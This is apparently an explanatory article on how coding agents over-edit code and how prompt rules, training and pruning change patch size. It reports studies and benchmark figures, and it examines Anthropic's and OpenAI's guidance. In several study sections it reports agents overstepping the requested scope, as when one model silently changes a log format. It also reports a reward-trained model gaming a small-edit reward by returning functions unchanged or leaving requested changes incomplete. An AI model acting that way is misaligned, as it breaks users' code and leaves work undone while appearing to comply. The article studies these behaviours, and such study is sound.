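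A larger problem is that the scores, like the resolve rate, don't reflect the size of the diff. According to Wu, the team's evaluations start with capability, testing whether Claude fully fixes the bug and passes all the tests when given a complete description of the task. Removing a rule against tidying neighbouring code could therefore double the length of every patch without changing the score. The team is building further evaluations of behaviour that annoys users, but Wu said that these don't yet cover everything. She told Willison that the team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt is an improvement.

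The April episode justifies this caution, because Anthropic had seen no regression then either until it looked at more evaluations. The July claim probably rests on better testing, since it came after the company had promised broader checks. But removing one line at a time can still miss harm that two lines cause together, and Anthropic said the brevity instruction did its damage in combination with other prompt changes.

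The reduction also applies only to the newest models. Wu said that older models keep the full prompt, so Anthropic evidently still thinks the rules are useful for them. Anthropic's tests don't cover the case where a developer deletes similar rules from an instruction file and then switches to a cheaper model.

### Advice that still differs by model

Anthropic still recommends explicit limits, even for its newer models. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in a copy dating from August 2026, recommends wording similar to the Opus 4.5 text to prevent unrequested refactoring at higher effort settings. This version calls for "the simplest thing that works well" and warns against both half-finished work and premature abstraction. The guide also recommends explicitly telling the model to verify its own work on long tasks, preferably by using separate agents to check it against the specification.

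For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic advises developers to delete instructions to verify, because the model checks its work unprompted and such instructions make it check too much. Anthropic still recommends limiting the scope of narrow tasks. Its sample text drops the list of forbidden additions and tells the agent to deliver what the user asked for "at the scope intended". An agent that sees a better approach should mention it in a sentence and carry on with the task as given. The sample also forbids quietly narrowing the task, which the Opus 4.5 text doesn't address.

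Meanwhile, an Anthropic course recommends putting "Run the tests before reporting a task complete, and show the output" in CLAUDE.md. A team that uses one instruction file for several models can't follow all of this advice at once. Keeping the line about tests seems safer, since it wastes some time and money on Opus 5, but leaving it out could let a bug through on a weaker model.

### OpenAI's guidance for Codex

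OpenAI had recommended short prompts well before Anthropic's reduction. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) summed up its advice for GPT-5-Codex as "less is more" and warned that too much prompting could reduce quality, because the model had already learned many good practices in training. Codex CLI is open source, so developers can read its built-in prompts.

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes a full starter prompt for the later GPT-5.3-Codex, with nearly the opposite emphasis to the rules that Claude Code's users had in April 2026. The prompt tells the agent to carry changes through "implementation, verification, and a clear explanation of outcomes", and to add tests when behaviour changes. The agent should address the root cause rather than "a narrow slice", and should cover every relevant part of the application so that its behaviour stays consistent. An agent that followed this last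 instruction would have looked for the export routine. The prompt sets some limits on edits, including a ban on speculative changes, but none as direct as Claude Code's line about cleanup around a bug fix.

The two companies' rules on duplicated code conflict. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Code instructed the agent to prefer three similar lines to a premature abstraction, whereas OpenAI's starter prompt instructs it to reuse or extract a shared helper instead of duplicating logic. The same request could therefore produce different diffs in the two harnesses even if the developer has written no rules about scope. OpenAI says it optimised the starter prompt for correctness, completeness and several other qualities, but it doesn't list diff size. The prompt may well lead to larger patches, and OpenAI has published no comparison showing how much larger.

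OpenAI's advice to developers also pairs limits with checks. Its *Best practices* recommends that an AGENTS.md file include "do-not rules", followed by what counts as done and how to verify it. For the newer GPT-5.5, OpenAI still tells developers to be explicit about test expectations and acceptance criteria.

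## Asking a model to preserve the original code: a controlled test on small bugs

*When Models Edit Too Much* tests a limit on edits more cleanly than any of the developers' reports. Zhu, Lim and Kan had models fix the same broken functions using otherwise identical prompts, with and without a request to keep as much of the original code as possible. With the request, the repairs were smaller and slightly more often correct. Anthropic measured how its brevity instruction affected Claude's code, but that instruction concerned the length of messages.

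### Functions with a known repair

The tasks come from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan took 400 of the reference solutions and injected one or two small bugs into each, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, `+` to `-` or `max` to `min`. They kept a task only if the broken version failed the tests. Undoing the injected change is a correct repair, so the researchers knew in advance how small a correct patch could be. This repair changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark) in half of the tasks and never affects more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines.

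Both requests describe what the function should do and include the broken code. The plain one ends with "Fix and complete my function", and the other adds "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The word "complete" may lead the model to add code, but it appears in both versions.

This preservation clause limits edits, and the experiment gives a model little chance to read it as a limit on effort. The model replies once, with a block of code, and has no tools for searching a project or running a test, so it has no such checks to skip. The results therefore measure over-editing but do not measure under-verification. The benchmark also contains no code outside the function, so Agent A's one-line repair of the pagination bug would have counted as perfect here, with no export routine for it to break.

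### Measuring the excess

To compare two versions of a function, Zhu, Lim and Kan strip out comments and formatting and count the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. They divide this count by the number of tokens in the longer version, which gives the distance d. The excess edit distance is then

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the corrupted code, G the known repair and M the model's output.

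Suppose the corrupted function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model returns a 150-token version that takes 60 token edits to reach from the corrupted code (say, 50 insertions and 10 replacements), d(M, C) is 60/150, or 0.40, and the excess is 0.39. Because d can't exceed 1, it grows slowly for very long outputs. Adding 900 tokens to the original 100 gives a distance of 0.90, and adding another 1,000 raises it only to 0.95.

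The researchers average E over passing repairs only, because a model that returned the broken code unchanged would otherwise score well for restraint. They also report added cognitive complexity, a score for branches, loops and nesting that the known repair doesn't have. They measure correctness by Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's one attempt passes all the tests.

To test whether reviewers prefer patches with a low E, three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority judged one patch easier to review, it had the lower E in 94.8% of cases. When a majority judged one more faithful to the original, it had the lower E in 96.9%. Lower added complexity matched their preferences only about 70% of the time.

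However, a high E doesn't always mean over-editing. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with high excess, an annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be legitimate alternative fixes, and marked four as unclear.

### What the clause changed

Under the plain request, some models rewrote far more than the bug required. One task contained an off-by-one error that could be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which validated the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Zhu, Lim and Kan conclude that the specification required none of the extra code, but the result shows only that the tests didn't require it. They then gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from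 2 to 60.

Extra code can also change what a function does in ways the tests miss. In one task, GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs in a function that logged processor measurements one record per line, but also changed the output to a single JSON array. The tests passed, yet any program that read the log line by line would have stopped working. Among 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 34.7% were annotated as changing outputs or side effects.

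The main comparison covers 50 settings. Each setting is one model, either with or without reasoning (thinking that the model writes out before it answers). The table gives the average and a few individual settings.

| Setting | Excess, plain request | Excess, with clause | Pass@1, plain request | Pass@1, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
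| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, no reasoning | 0.140 | 0.071 | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning | 0.232 | 0.171 | 82.0% | 78.2% |

The clause reduced the excess in all 50 settings, by a third on average. It reduced added cognitive complexity by 26.6% on average, though complexity rose in seven settings. Pass@1 rose in 40 settings, with an average gain of 2.3 points, or about nine more solved tasks per setting.

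The two averages for excess cover slightly different sets of repairs, because more repairs passed with the clause. That can't explain much of the drop, since even if the additional passing repairs had no excess, they would only have lowered the average from 0.195 to about 0.190.

The gain in correctness is small but probably not due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.1 points. That interval comes from resampling the models, so it doesn't reflect how the result might vary with a different 400 functions. Changes in individual settings are less reliable, since a score based on one attempt at each of 400 tasks has a standard error of about two points. DeepSeek R1's decline and many of the smaller gains may be noise. The researchers also ran three models eight times on each of 100 tasks. In those runs, the clause reduced the excess and raised Pass@1 by more than three points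 for every model.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the clause. GPT-5.5 with the clause had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it, so a developer who wants small diffs might gain more by switching models than by rewording the request.

Reasoning had no consistent effect. Under the plain request, it made repairs slightly smaller for most models compared, but it made Opus 4.7's slightly larger and GPT-5.5's considerably more complex. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's average excess was higher under the plain request (0.395 against 0.327) but lower with the clause (0.226 against 0.285), as if the model used the extra reasoning to pursue whatever aim it was given. DeepSeek V3.2 doesn't fit that pattern, because reasoning made its repairs larger even with the clause. Larger models didn't reliably make smaller edits either. In one family of open models, the excess under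 the plain request rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

### Other ways to ask

Zhu, Lim and Kan also tried three other instructions on one open model, Qwen3-14B.

| Instruction | Pass@1 | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |
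| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |

Only nine tasks separate the best Pass@1 from the worst, so the ranking by correctness means little. The differences in excess are much larger. The three-line budget produced the smallest edits with almost no loss in correctness, but every known repair in this benchmark fits within two lines, so the budget never ruled out a correct patch. Developers usually don't know the size of a repair beforehand, and a one-line budget would have ruled out Agent B's repair.

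The instruction to locate the bug first sets no limit on the size of the patch, yet it reduced the excess by more than the preservation clause did. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests that some over-editing happens because the model starts rewriting before it has worked out what is wrong.

### Why restraint might improve correctness

Zhu, Lim and Kan suggest that a request to change less makes repairs correct more often because it leads the model to treat the existing code as evidence to preserve rather than something to improve on. They compared the models' outputs but didn't test this interpretation.

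A simpler explanation is that a model that changes fewer lines has fewer chances to break one. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a similar study with bugs injected by language models, provides some evidence for this. It inspected failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every injected bug but introduced a new error elsewhere.

The clause may also work as a hint, because asking a model to keep as much code as possible implies that most of the code is right, which is always true in this benchmark. In a training experiment, Zhu, Lim and Kan found that rewarding a model only for small edits gave it a higher Pass@1 than rewarding it only for correctness (77.5% against 73.5%). They attribute this largely to their task design, in which the correct solution is also the one with minimal edits.

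If the hint accounts for much of the gain, the clause could do harm when the code needs a larger change. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) reports that, on programming-contest problems, models given a complex prompt that forced them to minimise the number of changed lines preserved more of the original code but solved fewer problems than with a simpler prompt. The two prompts also differed in complexity, so the limit may not be the only cause. The study proposes enforcing minimal edits only when the required change is small, which is sensible but requires someone to estimate the size of the change first.

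### Where the request did less

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* mainly measures precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. When the researchers removed the instruction to make minimal edits, precision fell for every model they tested, including by 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports the finding that models respond to such requests. But even with the instruction, the most precise of nine models reached only 72%, or 78% with the easiest tasks included.

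The researchers also let models try up to three times, with the tests and error messages in view. The models solved more tasks, but their precision didn't improve and sometimes fell. Claude Code was the most precise system in this setup, at about 50%. So running tests doesn't by itself keep a patch small, because a failing test gives the model a reason to change something else, and once the tests pass it has no reason to undo edits it didn't need.

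Some models hardly respond to a request to preserve the original code. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo3 7B, a small open model, on making specified changes to Rust functions written by five models, including Olmo3 itself. A strict prompt listed things to leave alone where possible, such as variable names and error handling. Under this prompt, edits became slightly smaller on code from three of the five models and larger on code from the other two. The share of edits that passed every test fell from 16.9% to 12.3% on functions by Qwen3.5, but rose from 12.4% to 19.3% on functions by Claude Haiku 4.5.

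Olmo3 failed most of these tasks under either prompt, and a model that can't identify the needed change may be unable to tell which code it can leave alone. Its size is probably not the whole explanation, since Zhu, Lim and Kan found that their clause reduced the excess in the Qwen2.5-Coder family, whose smallest model has half a billion parameters. The language may also have mattered. The task may have too, because adding requested behaviour gives a model more to decide than reversing an injected bug.

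These experiments also used short functions, where it is easy to keep edits small. Asking a model to preserve the original code may have less effect in whole repositories, since *Refine After Generation* (2026) links overlong patches there to design choices meant to make repair systems more capable, rather than to surface controls.

### Training a model to edit less

Developers can also train a model to preserve the original code. Zhu, Lim and Kan trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on programs with injected bugs. Trained to imitate the known repairs, it fixed 93.2% of programs with the kinds of bug it had seen in training but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded passing repairs and penalized their excess, it fixed 78.2% of the programs with new kinds of bug, with an excess of 0.050. Reinforcement learning didn't reduce the model's score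 on a general coding benchmark.

With a reward for correctness alone, the excess was 0.189. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) reports that over-editing worsened during this kind of training, even as repairs became more accurate. If AI companies train their models mainly to pass tests, this may be one reason so many models over-edit by default.

A reward for small edits can also make a model change too little. Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that combined test results with a penalty for large changes. The training roughly halved the model's edits, and on functions by the other four models, a larger share of edits passed every test. But the trained model returned about 20% of functions unchanged. When a task required it to use a new name throughout a function, it often left the old name in place, which kept the patch small but left the requested change incomplete.

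## Minimality instructions in whole repositories, and what the extra lines contain

Unlike a model repairing one function, an agent working in a whole repository can enlarge a patch by adding test files, documentation and scripts, and by revising its work many times before it stops. Two studies from 2026 compared the resulting patches with developers' own. *Refine After Generation* reports that systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small produced patches about as large as those from systems without the instruction. Goel and colleagues analyzed successful patches and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, most of the extra edits were tests. A developer who asks for a smaller diff may therefore get fewer tests and just as much unneeded code.

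### Patch sizes in 28 repair systems

*Refine After Generation* covers 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025. For each task a system resolved, the researchers divided the number of lines the system added or deleted by the number in the developer's patch, then averaged these ratios. By this measure, the median system's patches were 121.78% larger than the developers', or a little over twice the size.

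An average of ratios gives tiny fixes a lot of weight. Suppose a developer changes 1 line in one task and 100 in another, while a system changes 5 and 100. The ratios are 5 and 1, which average 3, so the system's patches count as 200% larger. In total, though, the system changed 105 lines and the developer changed 101, a difference of about 4%.

The researchers also sorted the systems by whether their prompts asked for small changes:

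| Instruction about patch size | Lines added or deleted, relative to developers | Net growth in lines, relative to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | +208.83% | +168.05% |
| None | +191.39% | +194.09% |
| Implicit | +49.65% | +9.56% |

They conclude that a prompt's wording matters far less than how a system produces its repairs. That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it, because no system ran with two different wordings. The groups also differ in their models, their tools and how much code they show the model. With the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patches were 18% larger than developers' in Agentless, which follows a fixed workflow, and 1,009% larger in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps. The preservation clause cut excess edits on single functions by a third, and differences as large as the one between Agentless and SWE-agent could easily hide an effect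 of that size.

Causation may run the other way, because developers have the most reason to add an explicit instruction to a system whose patches are too large. The instruction could then work well and still leave that group with larger patches than the others. The systems with implicit guidance may also produce small patches more because of their design than because of how the guidance is worded.

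The statistics are also weaker than they look. The significance tests treat every patch as a separate observation, but the wording varies only between systems, so there are at most 28 observations of it. The averages also can't include every system in full, because one system, from Z.ai, produced patches 15,143% larger on average, which alone would lift the average of any group containing it above 500%. The researchers don't list which systems each group contains, so readers can't check how they handled such cases.

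### Asking a model to shrink a finished patch

A second experiment in *Refine After Generation* comes closer to testing an instruction. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the issue, the relevant code and a finished patch from one of four systems, and asked it for a more concise one.

| System that wrote the patches | Tasks resolved before | Tasks resolved after | Excess size before | Excess size after |
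|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 215 | +18% | +1% |
| Moatless | 354 | 310 | +133% | +22% |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 303 | +691% | +42% |
| OpenHands | 359 | 330 | +127% | +8% |

The patches shrank dramatically, but each system lost between 29 and 44 resolved tasks, or 8% to 15% of its total. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 49 to 217 for a group of methods that includes prompting. In the detailed results, that range belongs to the three other methods.)

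Claude had no tests to run, so it had to judge which lines the fix depended on by reading alone, much like Agent A in the pagination example, which never looked at the export routine. A model that has explored the project and written the patch itself might remove lines more safely.

The researchers also trained RECAP, a small open model, to shorten patches. Across the four systems, it reduced the average excess from 242% to 4%, and the net change in resolved tasks ranged from −4 to +24 per system. In each system, RECAP broke between 19 and 28 correct patches and repaired between 23 and 43 incorrect ones.

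A model can also easily learn to cut too much during training. After imitating examples of concise patches, this model resolved 276 tasks on average, fewer than the 293 it resolved before training. A second stage, which trained it to prefer developers' patches to its own larger attempts, raised the average to 332.

Giving the model a way to check its cuts seems to help, though it doesn't make them reliable. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Gemini 3 Flash to shrink patches for Linux kernel bugs. The agent had up to six hours per patch and could run a script that reproduced the original crash. When it received only the finished patch, it removed only 2.1% to 5.5% of the lines, and between 3.8% and 6.8% of its results were invalid, for example because the bug came back or the patch grew. When it received only the record of edits that had led to the patch,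 it removed more lines, but up to 44.9% of its results were invalid.

### Why the request worked on single functions

These results are compatible with the benefits of the preservation clause in *When Models Edit Too Much*. That experiment changed only the wording, so it is good evidence that wording can affect a single edit. The comparison of 28 systems is much weaker evidence about wording, but it covers the setting where most developers use agents.

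An instruction may also have less effect over a long session. The model replied only once when working on single functions, whereas an agent in a repository may edit again after each failed test without undoing earlier edits it no longer needs. This would explain why systems that repeatedly revised their patches produced patches averaging 406% larger than developers' patches, compared with 96% larger for the other systems. The researchers treat this difference as an association too.

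The harder set in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* has 484 broken programs, 228 of them built from files of 110 to 1,222 lines in real repositories. When the models were instructed to make minimal edits, about 78% of the lines edited by Claude Opus 4.7 and 37% of those edited by GPT-5.1-Codex were necessary for the repair. Some models can therefore stay fairly precise on longer code. But the researchers compared prompts with and without the instruction only on the easier set, so the instruction's effect on longer code is unknown.

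The studies also used different measures. On single functions, the researchers measured changes to the function body and ignored comments. In repositories, they counted every line of the patch, including new test files. Adding a test file doesn't change the original code, so an agent could follow the preservation clause perfectly and still double the size of its patch.

### Undoing a patch one block at a time

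Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot CLI to find out what the extra lines contain. Of these patches, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, mostly feature requests, in five programming languages.

The researchers first replayed the edits in each agent's log to reconstruct how the patch was made. On SWE-bench Verified, they discarded the 3.3% of runs in which the replay didn't reproduce the final patch exactly. They then split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, counting a new file as one block, and traced each block to the last step that had altered it. A language model labelled most of these steps as debugging, fixing or cleaning up. Finally, they undid one block at a time, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if the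 tests failed without it.

In the worked example, `parse_date("")` should return nothing, but it raises an error. An agent's patch has four blocks: an input type check, the fix, a renamed variable and a debugging message. Undoing the fix makes the test fail, but undoing any other block does not, so only one of the four blocks is needed.

The method can be wrong about blocks that overlap. If two blocks guard against the same bad input, undoing either one alone changes nothing, so both look unneeded even though the program requires one of them. Its results also depend on how much the tests cover. On SWE-bench Pro, more than half of the developers' own code counted as unneeded on average, more likely because the tests have gaps than because the developers were careless.

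### Tests, documentation and code

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. A typical model therefore wrote slightly less code than the developer, and most of its extra lines were in test files or were not code.

Goel and colleagues define "extra edits" as unneeded blocks plus all test edits. They include every test edit because the benchmark resets the test files before grading, so undoing an agent's tests can't change the result. Of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, 61% were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting.

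The ratio of 2.33 makes agents look worse than they are because it compares the agent's code and tests with the developers' code alone. The developers wrote tests too, but SWE-bench stores those separately from the fixes so that it can grade with them.

Tests account for less of the excess in *Refine After Generation*. In the median system, only seven successful patches contained edits to tests or scripts for reproducing the bug, so most of the extra lines must have been elsewhere. But four systems produced patches more than 1,000% larger than developers', and in each of those systems at least 79% of successful patches contained such edits. Most of the study's 28 systems used older models than the ones in Copilot CLI, and averaging ratios inflates the excess on small fixes.

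The balance also depends on the task. On DeepSWE, code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%.

Goel and colleagues report that on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. Many patches lower these averages because they contain only one block, which is always needed since removing it would undo the fix. When the blocks from all patches are counted together, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

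A block that the tests don't need may still do something. To check, the researchers had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code, and ran them with and without the block. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they could check, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by suppressing an error on some inputs. They then ran the same scripts on the developer's version:

| Effect of an unneeded code block | Share |
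|---|---|
| Changed behaviour to match the developer's version | 35.5% |
| Changed behaviour that the developer had left alone | 44.6% |
| Changed behaviour, with a mixed result or no match | 8.4% |
| No change that the scripts could detect | 11.5% |

So about a third of these blocks were probably useful work that the tests had missed. Nearly half were changes the developer hadn't made, and a reviewer has to read those closely because they affect what the program does.

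When Goel and colleagues reclassified the first group as needed, the needed share became 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers, reversing the earlier comparison. That standard favours developers, since any behaviour in a developer's patch automatically matches that patch. If any change in behaviour counts as needed, whoever wrote it, the shares are 97.8% for agents and 97.0% for developers. The safest conclusion is that agents and developers write similar amounts of unneeded code on these tasks. Nobody has yet asked human reviewers which of the blocks they would remove.

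The averages combine models that differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved nearly the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet 0.34. The harness mattered much less. For three models that ran in both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the needed share on the same tasks was 92.6% in one and 92.3% in the other, despite the different built-in prompts.

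### How useful the added tests were

Tests were the largest class of extra edits, so Goel and colleagues measured their quality. They put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code of 271 tasks and recorded which tests failed.

| Tests | Injected bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing regression tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The task's own tests, which the agent never saw | 77.1% |

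The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the task's tests missed. A developer who deleted the agents' tests to shorten the diff would lose protection against later mistakes.

These tests provide less evidence that the fix was right. A test that an agent writes after its fix may only record what the new code does, and it would still catch an injected bug. In 52% of the patches with test edits, the agent wrote all the tests after its last needed change to the code. Only 8.7% of the patches with test edits had a logged test that failed before the fix and passed afterward, which is much stronger evidence that the fix works. The share was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra, so agents can work this way.

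Some of the tests also add to the excess. In patches with both test edits and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to something that existed only in the unneeded code. Even so, the agents' tests and the task's tests each caught only 31.2% of the bugs injected into the unneeded code.

### Where the unneeded code comes from

Mathai and colleagues blame the excess on the agent's search for a solution. The agent tries an idea, the tests fail, and some of the attempt stays in the patch after a later idea succeeds. In one example, SWE-agent changed 21 lines to fix a memory leak in Linux, but only three of those changes were necessary.

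Their tool removes groups of edits from a finished patch as long as the agent's own tests keep passing. They ran it on 333 patches that SWE-agent wrote with Claude Sonnet 4 for SWE-bench Verified. Of the lines it removed, 49.6% were in scratch scripts for reproducing bugs, 35.8% in build and configuration files, 11.5% in source code and 2.9% in tests. Almost all of the shortened patches still passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

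Goel and colleagues found few such leftovers in code. Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix. The findings differ partly because one study counts an abandoned attempt at a fix as a leftover and the other counts it as a fixing step. But code from later revisions was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first fix (29% against 25%), so abandoned attempts can't explain most of the difference.

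The studies also used different harnesses and models. The tool mostly removed scratch and configuration files. The scratch files came from at most 24 of the 327 patches that still passed the hidden tests, so an instruction to delete them before finishing would have shortened only a few patches. It would also have removed little of the unneeded code in Copilot CLI's patches, which the agents had written as part of the solution.

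### Removing unneeded code afterward

Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up finished patches without using the task's hidden tests. In the self-audit, a model was given the issue and its own patch (or a closely related model's), had to justify every block, and removed any it couldn't. In test-based pruning, a program undid a block whenever the agent's own tests and the repository's regression tests still passed without it.

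| Method | Precision: removed blocks that were unneeded | Recall: unneeded blocks removed | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Test-based pruning | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The self-audit missed most of the unneeded code but broke only 1.8% of patches. Pruning found about two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and it broke 10.9% of patches.

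That figure understates the damage from pruning. It covers the 2,495 patches for which the researchers could rerun the agent's tests, but 1,468 of those had only one block of code, which the program never removes. All the damage must have been in the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke roughly a quarter of the patches it could change.

Most blocks that the program wrongly removed implemented behaviour that no available test exercised. The agent's tests helped prevent such mistakes. When the program relied on the repository's regression tests alone, its precision on the same patches fell to 22.0%. An agent that leaves out tests to keep its diff small therefore makes it harder to remove unneeded code safely later.

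### What a limit on diff size might remove

These results don't come from giving agents a directive before they start work. But they suggest that on bug fixes like those in SWE-bench Verified, an agent told to keep the diff as small as possible would cut tests before unneeded code. Tests are the largest class of extra edits on those tasks, agents often write them last, and leaving them out doesn't make any existing check fail. Unneeded code is harder to cut because the agent wrote it as part of the fix and may believe it is necessary. On longer feature work, where more of the excess is code, tests may be less likely to be cut.

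Scoring agents by the size of the whole diff would reward them for leaving out tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited tests in 45 of its 367 successful patches, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 377. If test edits count as unneeded, the needed share of the diff is 85% for Sonnet and 27% for GPT. For code alone, it is 93% and 89%.

An instruction to stop as soon as the tests pass would have a similar effect. Goel and colleagues examined 3,031 runs in which the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed. Stopping at that point would have removed only about 2% of the code blocks. Most of the later work that left a lasting change was on tests, documentation or configuration files. Stopping early would also have left 83 patches that failed the task's tests, although the finished versions passed.

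Goel and colleagues drafted two prompts to reduce over-editing but didn't run them on working agents. The first tells the agent to undo an experimental edit when the idea behind it turns out to be wrong, and to leave no reproduction scripts or debugging messages behind. In the second, which they adapted for the self-audit, the agent sees its full diff before it submits and must explain why each block is "required to resolve the issue", then remove whatever it can't justify. A regression test isn't required to resolve an issue, so an agent that took this literally would delete its tests. The published self-audit results cover only code, so they don't show whether models deleted tests.

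They had also planned to test a preservation prompt, which they expected to reduce the unneeded blocks from fixing steps by at least 20% and those from debugging steps by less than 10%. They postponed the test because debugging steps leave little unneeded code. But that finding is a reason to run it, since it means most of the unneeded code comes from fixing steps, where they expected the prompt to work. Instead, they recommend better training and automatic pruning, and cite the comparison of 28 systems as evidence that minimality prompts barely help. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the prompt, and count code and tests separately.

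## A prompt against over-engineering across repeated changes to one program

A patch can be the right size for one request and still make the next one harder to implement. Studies of single patches can't detect this, because each task ends after one patch. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark released in March 2026, has agents change the same program repeatedly. SlopCodeBench also tested a prompt against over-engineering, which made the code cleaner from the start but did little to stop it from getting worse with each change.

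### Programs that agents extend themselves

Each problem begins with an empty directory and a specification. The agent writes a program, then has to extend its own code for each new specification it receives. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a page by one of the project's funders, lists 36 problems, each with three to eight stages (called checkpoints), for a total of 196 checkpoints. The first version had 20 problems. The specifications define only the program's external behavior, such as its commands and output format. The agent decides how to divide the code into files and functions, and never sees the tests.

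In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. It then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later for a new kind of rule that matches code structure. In the first version of the study, all seven setups passed every test at the first two checkpoints, although some had built a general rule handler and others had hard-coded the two original kinds of rule. At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, while GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark passed only 23.

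The researchers attribute this to early design decisions compounding. They may be right, but the setups also used different models, and a weaker model might have failed the third checkpoint even with a well-designed program. Giving every model the same two starting programs would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### Measuring verbosity and erosion

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of a list of wasteful patterns, such as nested `if` statements that could be combined.

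Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent routes through a function and is roughly one plus the number of branches. Each function f has a mass that also depends on its length in lines of code (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 36 lines, and four functions with a CC of 3 and 16 lines each. The large one has a mass of 12 × 6 = 72 and the small ones 3 × 4 = 12 each, so erosion is 72/120, or 0.6.

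A circuit simulator written by Opus 4.6 is an example of high erosion. Over eight checkpoints, its main function grew from 84 lines to 1,099 and its CC rose from 29 to 285. Nine commands each had a branch in that function, and the branches repeated the same code for reading options.

Gabriel Orlanski, who leads the project, describes both measures in *slop code bench* as surface properties and does not claim that they capture overall quality. That caution is justified, because erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next. It predicted higher cost, though line count predicted cost better. So in this benchmark, eroded code seems to be more expensive to extend, but there is little sign that it causes failures.

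### The three prompts

The baseline prompt tells the agent to implement a program that fully solves the specification, and adds, "That is all you need to do."

The second prompt, `anti_slop`, instructs the agent to minimise unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers, comments a person wouldn't write, and large numbers of helper functions. Much of this resembles Anthropic's wording against over-engineering. But `anti_slop` also instructs the agent to group related functions into files and to avoid functions that do everything, deep nesting, and long chains of `if` and `else`. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of only telling an agent not to over-engineer.

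The third, `plan_first`, has a similar list of things to minimise and sets out four steps: plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct in all edge cases, and then refactor.

From the second checkpoint on, `anti_slop` limits edits with the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below." An agent that has to add a tenth branch to a long chain then has conflicting instructions to avoid such chains and to leave existing code alone.

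### A cleaner start and continued decay

In the original experiment on 20 problems, `anti_slop` reduced the verbosity of the first program by 34.5% for GPT-5.4 and 33.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex. `plan_first` also lowered initial verbosity and erosion. Both measures then rose at rates that didn't differ significantly between the three prompts.

The results for the larger set of problems are averages over all checkpoints. Snorkel AI's leaderboard doesn't label the prompts, but the solve rates and costs match the researchers' labelled results. A checkpoint counts as solved here if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint, even if it fails tests from earlier checkpoints.

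| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
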